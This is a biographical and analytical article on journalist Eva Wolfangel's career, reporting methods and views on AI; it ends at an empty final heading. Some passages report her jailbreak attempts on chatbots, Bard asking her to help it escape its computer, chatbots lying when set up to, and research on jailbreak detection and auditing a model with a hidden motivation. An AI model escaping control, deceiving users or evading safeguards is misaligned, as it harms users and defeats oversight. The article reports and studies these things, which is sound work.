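# Eva Wolfangel: career, reporting and views on artificial intelligence

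## From a local newspaper to freelance technology reporting

Eva Wolfangel is a German freelance journalist, author and moderator who writes about artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and virtual reality. She works mainly for the weekly newspaper Die Zeit, its website Zeit Online and the public radio broadcaster Deutschlandfunk. In 2018 she won the European Science Writer of the Year award, and she spent the academic year 2019/20 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a fellowship for science journalists. She has also publicly argued for her own views on how dangerous AI is and how governments should regulate it.

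That argument is mainly about language models and AI agents. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word, which lets it answer questions and converse. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, so it can carry out tasks in several steps. Wolfangel's early work was on other subjects. She started with court reports and won her first big prize for a story about a satellite engine.

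### School, Berlin and the bakery

Most of what follows about Wolfangel's early years comes from Wolfangel herself. Her fullest account is in CASW Showcase's *An Interview with Eva Wolfangel*, which the Council for the Advancement of Science Writing, an American organisation, published after the 2018 prize. She caught what she calls the writing virus at school, where she wrote for the school newspaper. She claims that her teachers still rave about the letters she wrote to excuse herself for skipping class. While at school she was already freelancing for local newspapers, mostly reporting from the courts because she found those stories the most exciting.

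She studied cultural studies, history and literature at Humboldt University in Berlin and continued to freelance. She has never hidden that her studies were not technical, and she considers this an advantage in writing about computer science. The job market bothered her as a student, because there were many good journalists and few posts, and freelance fees kept falling. So she took night work in a bakery. She liked making bread, and for a while she told everyone, partly to provoke them, that she would stay a baker all her life.

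After her studies, she went to the employment office's careers service, where an adviser told her to forget about journalism because it had no future. A profile by the Knight Science Journalism Program at MIT, where she was later a fellow, describes a very similar conversation at Humboldt's own career office, where staff recommended something more *gescheit*, or sensible. These may have been two conversations, or slightly different versions of the same one. The advice was reasonable, since by her own account she was looking for work in 2003, at the height of the last major crisis of German newspapers. She says it only made her more determined.

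### The science pages and the 2008 prize

She started out as an editor at a local daily in southern Germany, which she does not name. The editor-in-chief valued her and let her design a few weekly science pages alone, and she remembers being her own boss. She says those pages won the German Aerospace Journalism Prize in 2008. Only big media outlets had won it before, and some of the editors there had never heard of her newspaper.

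Zeitenspiegel's *Award for Eva Wolfangel* (2008), a notice dated 29 May, differs on one point. In it, the German reporters' agency announced that she had received the Ludwig Bölkow Journalism Prize in Berlin the day before. This is almost certainly the prize she means, because the year and field match so closely. The aerospace group EADS, now Airbus, awarded it together with the German School of Journalism, in separate categories for print, radio and television. According to Zeitenspiegel, she won for a single report, about a doctoral student who had developed the satellite propulsion system for the first German moon mission. The story was unusual because such work is normally done in industry, not at universities, let alone by one doctoral student.

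So the jury seems to have honoured a single article, which may well have run on her science pages, rather than the pages as a whole. Her memory of the competition is more accurate, since the radio prize that year went to Bayerischer Rundfunk and the television prize to ZDF, both large public broadcasters. The sponsor was a company from the industry that the prize encouraged journalists to question. This is common in specialist journalism prizes, but it affects how much weight to give them.

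She says the success spurred her on, and she quit her job to go freelance. In the Knight programme's profile she gives a less cheerful reason, recalling that the newspaper offered her "No chance to write big articles, find my own topics". This is a little at odds with the picture of an editor who was her own boss. Both can be true, because a local daily can give a young editor a weekly science page and still have no room for a long *Reportage*, the German press's name for a narrative report built on scenes and people the reporter has observed.

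The dates are harder to reconcile. According to the Knight programme, she graduated in 2002 and then spent three years at a small local newspaper, so she would have left in about 2005. By her own account, she started in about 2003 and left after the 2008 prize, roughly five years later. A short biography, CASW Showcase's *Eva Wolfangel*, also dates her move to freelancing to 2008, after several years as an editor. The later date looks more likely, because Zeitenspiegel's notice dates the prize to 2008, and she could hardly have won it for pages at a newspaper she had left three years earlier.

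Even so, she had probably begun to work outside the newspaper before the prize finally led her to resign, because Zeitenspiegel already called her one of its own reporters the day after the ceremony. She may also have first done a traineeship, the usual way into a German newsroom, which typically lasts about two years. Two years of training and three as an editor would bring her from 2003 to 2008 and reconcile the two versions, but she mentions no traineeship in either.

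### Unanswered emails

The Knight programme's profile calls her first years as a freelancer "brutal". She had plenty of story ideas and emailed editors repeatedly, but got no answers. In the CASW Showcase interview, she describes the period as exhausting and says she kept thinking about giving up.

Part of the difficulty was that she was moving further into technology, training herself in it, and aiming at the big magazines instead of the regional press. She also wanted to write about technology using creative writing techniques. Many people told her that this could not work because science consists of facts and has no characters. Readers liked the pieces, though she concedes that they take more work.

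By the time of the 2018 prize, she had more requests for articles than she could comfortably handle and often had to research one piece while writing another. During the MIT fellowship, she said that she now had to learn to say no, and that this was a pity.

Wolfangel attributes the turnaround to perseverance and networking, and she tells young freelancers to hold on. Her story is poor evidence of their chances, because people who sent the same emails but gave up in the third year are not interviewed about their experience. She partly acknowledges this by limiting her advice to those who are convinced that freelancing is right for them and adding that it does not suit everybody.

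### How she won the European prize

The Association of British Science Writers (ABSW) runs the European award. In 2018, journalists' associations around Europe each nominated a candidate, a jury chose three finalists, and the organisers announced the winner on stage. Wolfangel says each country had one nominee, but the list published by the World Federation of Science Journalists (2018) includes two each from Greece and Portugal, nominated by different associations. The list's heading gives the number of nominees as 18, but it contains 20 names.

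The three judges were Cristina Gallardo, news editor of the British publication Research Fortnight; Hester van Santen of the Dutch media company NRC, who had won the previous round; and Sabine Louet, editor of Euroscientist. The other finalists were Martin Enserink, international news editor of the journal Science, and Nathaniel Herzberg, a science journalist at Le Monde. Unlike Wolfangel, both had the support of a large newsroom. The announcement came at the European Conference of Science Journalists in Toulouse, scheduled for 8 July 2018, and the Association of British Science Writers' *Award Winners 1966-2023* confirms that she won.

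The WPK, the German science journalists' association, nominated her. In its nomination, which CASW Showcase quotes, the WPK called technology journalism a "difficult and unemotional field" and credited her with showing that one can write pieces in it "that surprise and touch people". It also praised her clarity of thought and expression, and the unusual ways she finds into unwieldy topics. A nomination is advocacy and does not reveal what the jury thought, but this one shows that her German colleagues chose to put her storytelling first. Wolfangel believes that the jury rewarded the same thing, her attempt to combine science journalism, technical subjects and creative writing.

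The ABSW's list of winners offers the finalists' submitted work in English translation, so at least some of the judges presumably read Wolfangel's German prose in translation. Translation mostly preserves the structure, scenes and choice of people, and less of the wording. Wolfangel says the judges' decision in such a contest is always a bit subjective and takes luck.

The award was for several stories, ranging from one on the life and work of Russian cosmonauts to one on a company that identifies online bank customers by biometric traces. CASW Showcase's *Awards* lists the bank story, "Who Was That?", as published in Die Zeit on 1 June 2017.

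Some biographies call her European Science Journalist of the Year, which is another name for the same prize. The ABSW used that name when it opened the following round, and the World Federation of Science Journalists listed Wolfangel among the earlier winners. The winner of that round was to receive £1,000, so a freelancer benefits mainly from the reputation the award brings.

### MIT and the two prizes of 2020

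The Knight Science Journalism Fellowship brings working science journalists to MIT for an academic year. Wolfangel was a fellow in 2019/20 and spent part of her nine months there on a project about virtual reality as a meeting place for journalists and their audiences. She also studied cybersecurity with a former IT security adviser to Barack Obama, according to *Eva Wolfangel*, her author page on Worldcrunch, a site that published journalism from around the world in English. The Knight Science Journalism Program at MIT's alumni entry, *Eva Wolfangel*, lists her in the class of 2020, which explains why sources give different years for the fellowship.

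Wolfangel won two German prizes in 2020. Silbersalz Festival's *Eva Wolfangel*, a biography for a science and media festival, lists them as the German Reporter Prize, for a reportage about living in virtual worlds, and the Georg von Holtzbrinck Prize for Science Journalism. HITS's *Colloquium Eva Wolfangel*, which announces a talk she gave at a German research institute, uses the same text word for word, so it is not independent confirmation. Speakers usually supply such texts themselves.

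The biography gives no title for either winning text. *What I Learned About Reality in VR*, an English essay from Wolfangel's time at MIT, describes how she befriended people in virtual reality and then travelled to Kuwait and the United States to meet them. Judging by its subject, the reportage that won the Reporter Prize may well tell the same story, though nothing in the essay identifies it as a version of that piece.

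Less is certain about the Holtzbrinck prize. The call for entries, Holtzbrinck Publishing Group's *25 Jahre Georg von Holtzbrinck Preis für Wissenschaftsjournalismus* (2020), had categories for text, electronic media and young journalists born in 1991 or later. Wolfangel finished university in 2002, so if she won in that round it was for text or electronic media. Several of her other biographies mention the Reporter Prize but not this one. That is no reason to doubt that she won it, since short biographies leave things out, but the festival text is still the main evidence.

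### Where her work appears

Wolfangel's work for Die Zeit is the best documented, because the 2017 bank story is a dated article. Biographies from around the time of the fellowship usually list Die Zeit, the magazines Geo and Der Spiegel, and the Swiss daily Neue Zürcher Zeitung (NZZ), along with radio features and reports from virtual worlds for RiffReporter, a journalists' cooperative. The World Federation of Science Journalists' note on past winners of the European prize adds the Munich daily Süddeutsche Zeitung. *Eva Wolfangel*, a speaker biography from Documentary Campus, which trains documentary makers, lists the Swiss online magazine Republik. These sources state only in general terms that she has written for the outlets, without citing dated articles.

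A more recent list of outlets she writes for, on the conference platform Sched for a 2026 event, has Die Zeit, Zeit Online, Deutschlandfunk, Technology Review and the Swiss reportage magazine Reportagen. Der Spiegel and the NZZ are not on it, but such lists are selective, so she may still write for them.

Her subjects have also changed. Biographies from the fellowship period still listed space travel, the field of her 2008 prize, among her specialities. By 2026 it was no longer listed, and her specialities were artificial intelligence, virtual reality, cybersecurity and the ethics of technology. Her book on hackers and cyberwar, *Ein falscher Klick* ("One Wrong Click"), came out in the autumn of 2022. The three articles on her Worldcrunch page, all from 2025, fit the newer profile. They cover Russian interference in the German election (February), Europe's digital sovereignty (May) and, in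 a piece written with Lenz Jacobsen, how ChatGPT is flattening the way people talk (August).

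## How she reports on technology

Wolfangel writes about technology through the people who build it, use it or suffer from it. As a young freelancer, she met the objection that science has no characters. Her stories do have them, including researchers, bank customers and hackers, but the objection has some merit when she has to explain how a technology works. A scene can show what somebody did, but not how an algorithm works, because a reporter can't watch that happen.

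In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a podcast interview from autumn 2023 by Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb), Wolfangel said that in her experience reportage helps many people approach subjects they think are too technical for them. She is well placed to judge that, but her experience doesn't show whether those readers understand the technology any better afterwards.

Some of Wolfangel's scenes explain an idea with almost no terminology. In her essay on virtual reality, she visits Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, who holds that what we perceive is a model our brain produces. He points to the red sofa in his office and asks whether it is real. He tells her that the red belongs to the model. She sits down and finds the sofa as soft as she expected, which illustrates the rest of his theory, that something feels real when the brain has predicted it accurately.

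### From a chance conversation to a first draft

In her interview with CASW Showcase, Wolfangel says that all her widely discussed reports began with open-ended background research. She spends a lot of time at scientific conferences and approaches researchers between lectures, without knowing whether it will lead to an article. She finds that researchers do not intuitively know which part of their work is a story. Few of her articles start from a press release. She doubts that a salaried editor could work this way, because newsrooms hardly ever pay anyone to explore a subject without a plan to publish. A freelancer has to fund this research herself, and Wolfangel admits to wondering whether it will be worth it.

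Then she looks for protagonists, who are often not the first people to come to mind. The hardest part is persuading them to let her watch them deal with other people for a few days, rather than just give an interview or, worse, show her their PowerPoint slides. Those who agree may be untypical, since some enjoy attention and others have a product to sell, a drawback she does not discuss.

She tries to do all the interviews and visits close together and to write straight afterwards, while she still remembers the scenes clearly. Piles of notes give her writer's block, so she wrote the drafts of her best stories on the train, where the internet is bad and there is nothing else to do. The six hours from Stuttgart to Berlin are enough for a first version with a beginning, an end and the main scenes. She checks the text against her notes and adds facts only after that. This may well help with writer's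 block, but it makes the checking especially important, because a writer who already likes a scene has a reason to keep it.

She prefers describing things with comparisons rather than adjectives, because comparisons are more concrete and easier to understand. Her interviewer singled out her comparison of a computer screen to the game Minesweeper. Such comparisons rarely occur to her while she is interviewing someone. They come in the breaks, when she seems to be doing nothing, which is another reason for long visits.

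### The bank story

Her 2017 report for Die Zeit, "Who Was That?", is the best-documented example of the method. At the EuroScience Open Forum, a large European science conference, a privacy researcher told her about an Israeli start-up that had emerged from the secret service and applied espionage technology to millions of unsuspecting bank customers. Wolfangel did not want to cover this by phone and had to persuade an editorial team to let her visit the company in Tel Aviv. She argues that she learns much more about sensitive subjects on site, because she can wait and try again when people are reserved or want to hide something.

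According to the summary on CASW Showcase, Wolfangel reported that everyone who makes a bank transfer online leaves unique biometric tracks. A "discreet company" uses these tracks to identify millions of users for the banks without the users' knowledge.

The summary does not name the company. BioCatch, whose founder came from an Israeli army intelligence unit, fits the description, but nothing confirms that it is the firm she visited. Its product shows how such identification works. The NZ Herald reported that the Royal Bank of Scotland used BioCatch's software to record more than 2,000 gestures once a customer logged in. On a phone, the software measures the angle at which people hold the device, which fingers they use, how hard they press and how fast they scroll. On a computer, it records their typing rhythm and how they move the mouse. It builds a profile from these measurements and compares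 every later visit with it, so it can detect a thief who has the right password but types differently from the customer.

Academics had proposed the basic idea, analysing keystrokes and mouse movements, more than 20 years earlier, according to ISRAEL21c's *Hackers meet their match*. A more technical reporter might have concentrated on how well the system works. BioCatch claimed 99 per cent accuracy in detecting impostors, which means little without the rate of false alarms. Wolfangel emphasised that customers did not know about the system. This matters more when their profiles are shared, and ISRAEL21c also reported a plan to share BioCatch's profiles across 1,100 financial institutions. The banks have a reasonable defence, since the system protects customers' money and explaining exactly what it measures would also inform thieves.

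### Trying things out herself

Wolfangel often makes herself the test subject. In Tokyo she wore two extra robotic arms and controlled them with her feet. She also tries to trick chatbots into saying things they should not, to test their safeguards. She told bpb that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, had said it loved her and wanted to marry her. It also asked her to help it get out of the computer and get a body, and said it wanted to save humanity. She suspected that these statements came from fiction in the training data.

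She said it was impossible to get such answers from OpenAI's chatbot. She attributed this to stricter filters, which she thought also made its answers more boring and less creative. She concluded that developers cannot get both good behaviour and full performance.

Her trials support only part of this. A single declaration of love shows that Google's safeguards had gaps. But the two chatbots ran on different models with different training, so the filters may not be why one was duller. Testing that would require comparing the same model with and without its filters over many attempts, and she mentions no such comparison.

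Her attempt to have AI write her emails was more mundane but probably more informative. The drafts sounded so unlike her that revising them took longer than writing the emails herself, so she stopped. She still liked using language models to suggest headlines. These experiences were all with 2023 models.

### Virtual reality, and an idea about trust

Her longest experiment began in June 2016, when she put on a headset in her office and entered AltspaceVR, a virtual meeting place where people appear as avatars. On her first day, a man's avatar came much too close and grabbed her avatar's chest. She froze, although she knew he had not touched her body. She asked other women there and learned that sexual harassment was common. This is a good argument for her way of working, because a demonstration by the operator would hardly have shown the harassment.

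The visits to her virtual friends are harder to defend. Neither the friend in Kuwait nor the one in Spokane, Washington, wanted her to come, but she persuaded both. In Spokane she found a seriously ill man on a mattress in a basement. He had lost his home and his headset. Wolfangel writes that she cursed her research and asked herself why she was intruding, but she still published the scene.

She reported from virtual worlds for RiffReporter as a "VR-Reporterin". At MIT she wanted to go further and hold interviews in virtual reality with the audience present. She would question a brain researcher or a quantum physicist, and everyone could fly through a model of the brain or open the box with Schrödinger's cat. She argued that people learn better when they explore something together, and that virtual classrooms with desks and a blackboard make poor use of the medium.

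The other purpose was to win back trust in the media. Wolfangel told the Knight Science Journalism Program at MIT that readers could come along to an interview and see how journalists work. In her essay on virtual reality, she adds that they could debate research and fact-checking with the reporters. In AltspaceVR she had met people who were sceptical of journalists but surprisingly open in conversation. She concedes that this evidence is anecdotal. People who put on a headset to spend an evening with a reporter are also probably less hostile than the readers she most wanted to reach.

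The project seems to have gone no further than experiments. Shortly before her book came out in 2022, ZKM, a centre for art and media in Karlsruhe, still introduced her as a journalist trying out new formats in virtual reality. Her conference biographies from 2024 and 2026 mention neither these formats nor RiffReporter. Microsoft, which owned AltspaceVR, closed it in March 2023, so a project based there would have had to move anyway.

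### Ein falscher Klick

*Ein falscher Klick* (Wolfangel, 2022) came out of the same year in America. It starts with a Harvard seminar taught by Eric Rosenbach, the former Obama adviser mentioned in her biographies, who was responsible for the US Defense Department's cyber strategy from 2011 to 2014. For homework, he had her write him a spear-phishing email, a message tailored to one person to make them open a harmful attachment. She spent a night researching him online and got an A, which meant he had found the email trustworthy.

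Wolfangel writes in her first sentence that she "hacked" Rosenbach. Strictly speaking she did not, because he had ordered the email himself and the grade only recorded that he would have believed it. Her point about how little research such an attack takes still holds, but opening with a strong scene risks overstating what happened.

The 352-page book has four parts. The first follows criminal hackers, and the second covers state hackers and the beginnings of cyberwar. The third describes attacks that get out of control, some with life-threatening consequences for bystanders, and the fourth asks why people are so vulnerable and what helps. Wolfangel travelled to Russia, Ukraine, Britain, the Netherlands and the United States for the book. She found that criminal and state hacking are often hard to tell apart because each side benefits from the other. She also argues that even supposedly good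 state hacking, aimed at criminals, weakens everyone's security.

Her first protagonist is Sergey Pavlovich, whom she visited in Moscow in October 2021. He had built up an online forum for stolen credit card data before his arrest in 2004, when he was about 20, and he spent ten years in Belarusian prisons. Now he interviews masked criminals on YouTube and insists he is one of the good guys. Wolfangel quotes him, then points out that his advertising income is so high partly because his guests give tips to beginners.

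She wants readers to understand what such people are after, and gives an example of what happens when investigators do not. In 2014 the American bank JPMorgan Chase discovered that intruders had taken data on 83 million customers but no money. Russia had just annexed Crimea, and the bank and the media soon blamed Russian state hackers. The FBI eventually traced the attack to criminals who wanted investors' contact details for stock fraud. The example is persuasive, but a single case cannot show how often investigators make this mistake.

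Wolfangel found it harder to persuade victims to talk than to persuade the ex-hacker. Hellmann, a logistics company in Osnabrück with almost 11,000 employees, went offline after an attack shortly before Christmas 2021. Wolfangel noticed because the attackers had put several gigabytes of its internal data on the darknet, and she persuaded the company to let her visit for a report in Die Zeit. She writes that most companies refuse because they are ashamed and afraid of provoking more attacks. She thinks this silence keeps everyone vulnerable.

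Press reviews of the book are hard to find, but public institutions took it up. The bpb issued a special edition of *Ein falscher Klick* (2023), and the Goethe-Institut, which promotes German culture abroad, put an extract online in Arabic as *نقرة خاطئة*. APuZ (2023), a bpb journal, ran her essay on how well cybercrime gangs organise themselves and why they so often beat the authorities. This shows that the institutions found her work useful for civic education, but it doesn't show how critics judged the book.

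### What an outsider can miss

Wolfangel argues that her non-technical background makes it easier to keep an independent view and to ask what a technology will do to people's lives. She also calls herself a fan of new technologies and says she does not mean to warn people off them. She asks what could go wrong so that society can decide what it wants.

The bank story only partly fits this argument. She asked about the customers, but a privacy researcher gave her the tip, so a specialist had seen the problem first. She is also no longer much of an outsider. Around 2012 she wrote her first articles on what people now call AI, covering simulations of pedestrian crowds and what makes a voice likeable. Rosenbach's seminar included several days of technical training. She says her experience helps her tell hype from substance.

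Someone without technical training can miss an error that sounds plausible, and a vivid protagonist is easy to trust. In the book, Pavlovich says that the second track of a card's magnetic stripe contains the owner's name, and that the code 201 marks a card valid only in its home country. Wolfangel prints this uncorrected. Under the international standard for bank cards, the second track holds no name, and 201 marks a chip card that works abroad. Pavlovich was speaking from memory about a business he had left long before.

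The bpb interview contains similar slips. She dates the leap in deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, to 2016 or 2017, but its breakthrough in image recognition came in 2012. She also names Bard as the system in a Microsoft study that was about OpenAI's GPT-4. The second slip may be the transcriber's, since the transcript also gives two different years for the recording. These errors matter for a claim like the one about chatbot filters, where the consequences depend on how the system works, but they don't weaken her points about surveillance or harassment.

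### Talks, moderation and jury work

Wolfangel gives talks in German and English, sits on panels and moderates discussions. The organisers' biographies list her general subjects but rarely the topics of individual appearances. She has speaker profiles with re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society, and CPDP, a conference on privacy and data protection. Swiss Cyber Storm, a security conference, listed her in 2024.

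She also hosts the technology podcast "They Talk Tech" with Svea Eckert, a journalist at the public broadcaster ARD, according to the Protestant magazine chrismon. She wrote for chrismon about René Rehme, a hacker with a dark past who now breaks into the systems of universities and public authorities to improve them.

There is little documentation of her jury work. The Nine Dots Prize, an international prize for new thinking about social problems, lists her as a board member. Her biography there was written after her time at MIT and doesn't give her dates of service. None of her biographies mentions a teaching post. In 2026 she was on the speakers' list for the conference of Netzwerk Recherche, the German association of investigative journalists. According to her Sched profile for the conference, she "can't help" trying out future technologies herself.

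## Her case in 2023: misuse, regulation and public choice

Wolfangel explained her views on AI at length in her podcast interview with bpb in autumn 2023. ChatGPT was almost a year old, and the European Union was still negotiating its AI law. The host, Jöran Muuß-Merholz, built the conversation around *QualityLand*, a satirical novel by Marc-Uwe Kling in which algorithms run most of daily life.

By then she had been writing about artificial intelligence for about ten years, although her first articles, on pedestrian crowds and likeable voices, did not use the term. Later she covered software that detects depression or reliability from a person's voice. In a shorter version of the interview, she told bpb that AI is ultimately statistics. A system receives many examples of inputs and the outputs people want, looks for patterns in them, and predicts the output for a new input.

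### Fluency and intelligence

Wolfangel thinks people easily mistake fluent language for intelligence. She mentioned a common criticism of the Turing test, which a machine passes if people talking to it take it for a human. Critics say the test mainly exposes people's assumption that whoever talks well must be clever. She pointed out that language models often produce nonsense or make subtle mistakes that are hard to notice.

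But she was surprised by how much they seemed to understand about the world, and cited a trick question from psychology: how many animals of each kind did Moses take onto the ark? Most people say two, although it was Noah's ark. Wolfangel said that older models often made the same mistake, while the newest ones answered correctly at once. This is weak evidence of understanding, because the question is well known and the training data very probably contained it along with the answer.

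She considered language models a new and more general stage of AI, but would not predict where they would lead. Researchers at Stanford had told her that nobody could plan more than six months ahead. She also complained that people confuse general AI with the superintelligence they fear. In her view, a system with more uses does not automatically lead to humanity's downfall.

### Lying on instruction

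Wolfangel saw no sign that an AI would decide by itself to wipe out humanity. She said nobody had found an AI with a motivation of its own, and she did not know where such a motivation would come from. She thought misuse by people was the greater and more realistic danger, because people had misused earlier technologies too.

Her main example was lying. A researcher had shown her that the newest chatbots would lie to someone if it was useful in the situation he had set up. She stressed that they had nothing to gain from this and were only following what people had specified. She worried about how well they lied. A chatbot has a fairly accurate picture of what the other person knows and assumes, so it can tailor the lie, and criminals or spies could exploit this.

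An AI's lack of a motive to cause a catastrophe is weaker evidence against the danger than Wolfangel suggests, though. A system could cause one by using means people would never have approved to pursue a goal they gave it. She came close to this point herself when she said that AI systems get around rules without malice.

She also expected the question to change once models had tools, which would greatly affect what they could do in the physical world. She mentioned Microsoft's "Sparks" paper, the study of GPT-4 that she took to be about Bard, in which the model gave a researcher instructions for dealing with a water leak at home. AI agents can now use tools, at least on computers, and their behaviour became part of the 2026 dispute over extinction warnings.

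### Rules inside the system

Asked whether rules could control AI, Wolfangel said many of the attempts she had seen went wrong. A researcher had told her about a system with a racist bias. His team removed ethnic origin from the data, but the system inferred it from names and addresses.

This happens because other data also held the deleted information. If past decisions disadvantaged an ethnic group whose members often live in the same districts, a system that learns from those decisions will rate those districts lower. Deleting the addresses as well only helps until the system picks up another pattern linked to ethnic origin. Wolfangel said that if developers keep removing data, the system will eventually have nothing left to work with. One alternative, which she did not discuss, is to keep the information on ethnic origin and use it to check whether the results differ between groups.

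She treated the filters on chatbots as the same problem, but they usually fail because users can try one wording after another until something gets through, as she did in her own experiments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. The company, which makes the Claude models, finished the system in October 2026 and compared it with the bug bounties it had run since April, which offered outsiders rewards for finding jailbreaks. The decision to build such a system suggests that the company's filters were still unreliable.

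Her other claim, that stricter filters make a model duller and less capable, is harder to test. Models have become far more capable since 2023 even though companies have added safeguards. This doesn't refute her, because the same models might be better still without the safeguards.

Some filters are now designed in a way that should reduce the loss of usefulness. Anthropic's system tests classifiers, which are programs that screen for particular content, in this case chemical and biological weapons. Such a filter should not make a headline or a birthday poem more boring. The loss should fall mainly on people whose legitimate questions about biology or chemistry are blocked by mistake. It remains unclear how large that loss is, and whether rules overall reduce usefulness less than they did in 2023.

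### Europe and the data protection law

Muuß-Merholz asked whether it was then pointless to think about rules for AI. Wolfangel said no, but that she would start with regulation. She said society should consider which properties of AI it cannot control, and then decide what it does and does not want to use AI for. She had expressed a similar view in 2020, when she told the Knight Science Journalism Program at MIT that if as many people as possible discussed technology, "it will be a good future".

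Wolfangel cited the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018, as evidence that Europe can impose rules on American technology companies. Many Germans doubt that their country, or even Europe, can do this. During her time at MIT, she heard people from the big companies say that they had to take the law seriously, had adapted their systems to it and saw no point in building a different version for the rest of the world. She said some US states had copied it. She admitted that companies still break the law, but said she had seen far more good effects than the public debate suggests.

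Companies' actions are better evidence of their practices than what their representatives say at a university, and the record is mixed. In 2018 Microsoft extended the main GDPR rights to its customers worldwide, but Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish terms of service to its American ones, which put them outside the GDPR's reach. California also passed a privacy law in 2018, but "copied" is too strong, because that law mostly lets people object to the sale of their data, whereas the GDPR requires a legal basis for using the data at all.

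### How far the AI Act is in force

The AI Act, which the EU published in July 2024, largely follows the approach Wolfangel recommended, since most of its rules depend on what people use AI for. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, manipulation and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Emotion recognition is closely related to the voice analysis she had reported on. The Act permits "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications or marking exams, on certain conditions. It departs from her approach by regulating general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, according to their capabilities.

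In July 2026, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk rules. The dates below come from the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, and from *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

| Applies from | Rules |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models (until August 2027 for models already on the market) |
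| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and the start of enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |

At the beginning of December 2026, all the bans apply, but the requirements for high-risk systems do not. This matters for her argument because few employers or banks run a banned system, while many use software to rank applicants or assess borrowers.

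Much of the problem behind the delay was on Europe's side, so the delay doesn't support the objection Wolfangel was answering, that American companies ignore European law. Companies were supposed to be able to show compliance by following technical standards, but the European standards bodies missed their deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament, they published the first of these standards in October 2026 and were still working on the others.

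The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo disagrees with the law itself. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU has only given itself more time.

The ninth ban also shows that Wolfangel's distinction between regulation and built-in rules has limits. A company can stop selling an app made for undressing people in photos. But a company whose general image generator can produce the same pictures will presumably have to rely on filters, the method she distrusts.

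### The human who signs off

Wolfangel's most original argument was about human control. She had spoken to a researcher who developed a system to help with decisions in emergency rooms, where doctors have little time to weigh a patient's medical history and symptoms. The system could draw on data from many doctors' careers. His team's simulations suggested that it would save many lives if it always made the decision.

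She said that when people ask what happens if such a system is wrong, they are always told that a human checks and approves the decision, but that this only works if the human can understand why the system recommended it. Algorithms meant to explain a decision reconstruct the likely factors afterwards, from outside, and she considered the result only an approximation. If researchers don't solve this, society has to decide which decisions it will accept without an explanation. She left open whether saving lives would justify doing without an explanation.

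Her argument is convincing where approval is a formality, but it sets too strict a standard for medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it worked. They could trust a diagnostic system on the same grounds if it did well in trials with real patients, which are much stronger evidence than simulations. Explanations matter more when nobody can observe the mistake. An employer never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, so only the reasons can reveal discrimination, which was one of the dangers Wolfangel mentioned.

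Researchers have made progress since then. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for translating a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes internally, into readable text. One copy of the model turns the activations into an explanation, and another predicts the original numbers from that text alone. The researchers train both copies to make the predicted numbers match the originals more closely.

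They tested the method on a model they had deliberately trained to have a hidden motivation. An auditor trying to find it succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the method and in less than 3 per cent without it. This is a clear improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85 per cent of the time. The explanations can also be wrong, and sometimes mention details that were not in the text the model was reading. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes in the explanations and tries to confirm them by other means, which a doctor in an emergency room has no time to do.

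Understanding a model completely has become less of a priority. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has shifted towards work that should help with safety within 6 to 18 months. He also warns that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. This affects the simplest way to get an explanation, which is to read the model's written reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025).

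Cammarata is less cautious, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons, the basic computing units, even in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, knowing what single neurons respond to does not yet explain why a system rejected a particular applicant, so Wolfangel's 2023 assessment still holds on that question.

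She had also wondered whether politicians understood this, because the planned EU law seemed to require explanations that science could not provide. The final law requires less. Under Article 86 (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*), people can ask whoever used a high-risk system to explain its role in a decision that significantly affects them, and the main elements of that decision. A bank, for example, can probably do this without knowing what happened inside the model.

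*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation given under the article must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. According to a piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the right is unlikely to have much practical effect, because it covers only certain high-risk systems and the GDPR already contains an equivalent.

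### Schools, care and private decisions

Wolfangel was open to AI in schools and happy to leave vocabulary practice to computers, along with some of the lecturing. She thought that lecturing didn't reach every pupil and that teachers overrated it. She wanted the time saved to go to discussion and critical thinking, since she would rather debate her opinions with a person than with a machine. She found young people more willing than her own generation to try things out, but surprisingly uncritical. Many had copied a chatbot's fabrications into their homework.

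She was more sceptical about care robots, and asked whether society wants to save money on human contact in health care. The same question applies to her hopes for schools, because a school authority that saves teaching time can employ fewer teachers instead of using the time for discussions.

She expected AI to take over routine tasks and to affect desk workers more than those who repair cars, sell food or work with people. In her own dystopia, which was about communication, a few large companies decide through their algorithms which topics become important. She said this will happen if society lets things take their course. She also worried that systems that predict people's interests would stop showing them anything that might change their minds.

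She advised people to vote, learn how the technology works, talk about it with friends, and leave services that collect too much data. She was optimistic that companies would lose influence if enough people left. Leaving a messaging app is hard, because someone who switches to a more private one can only use it to write to friends who switch too.

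## The 2026 dispute over extinction warnings

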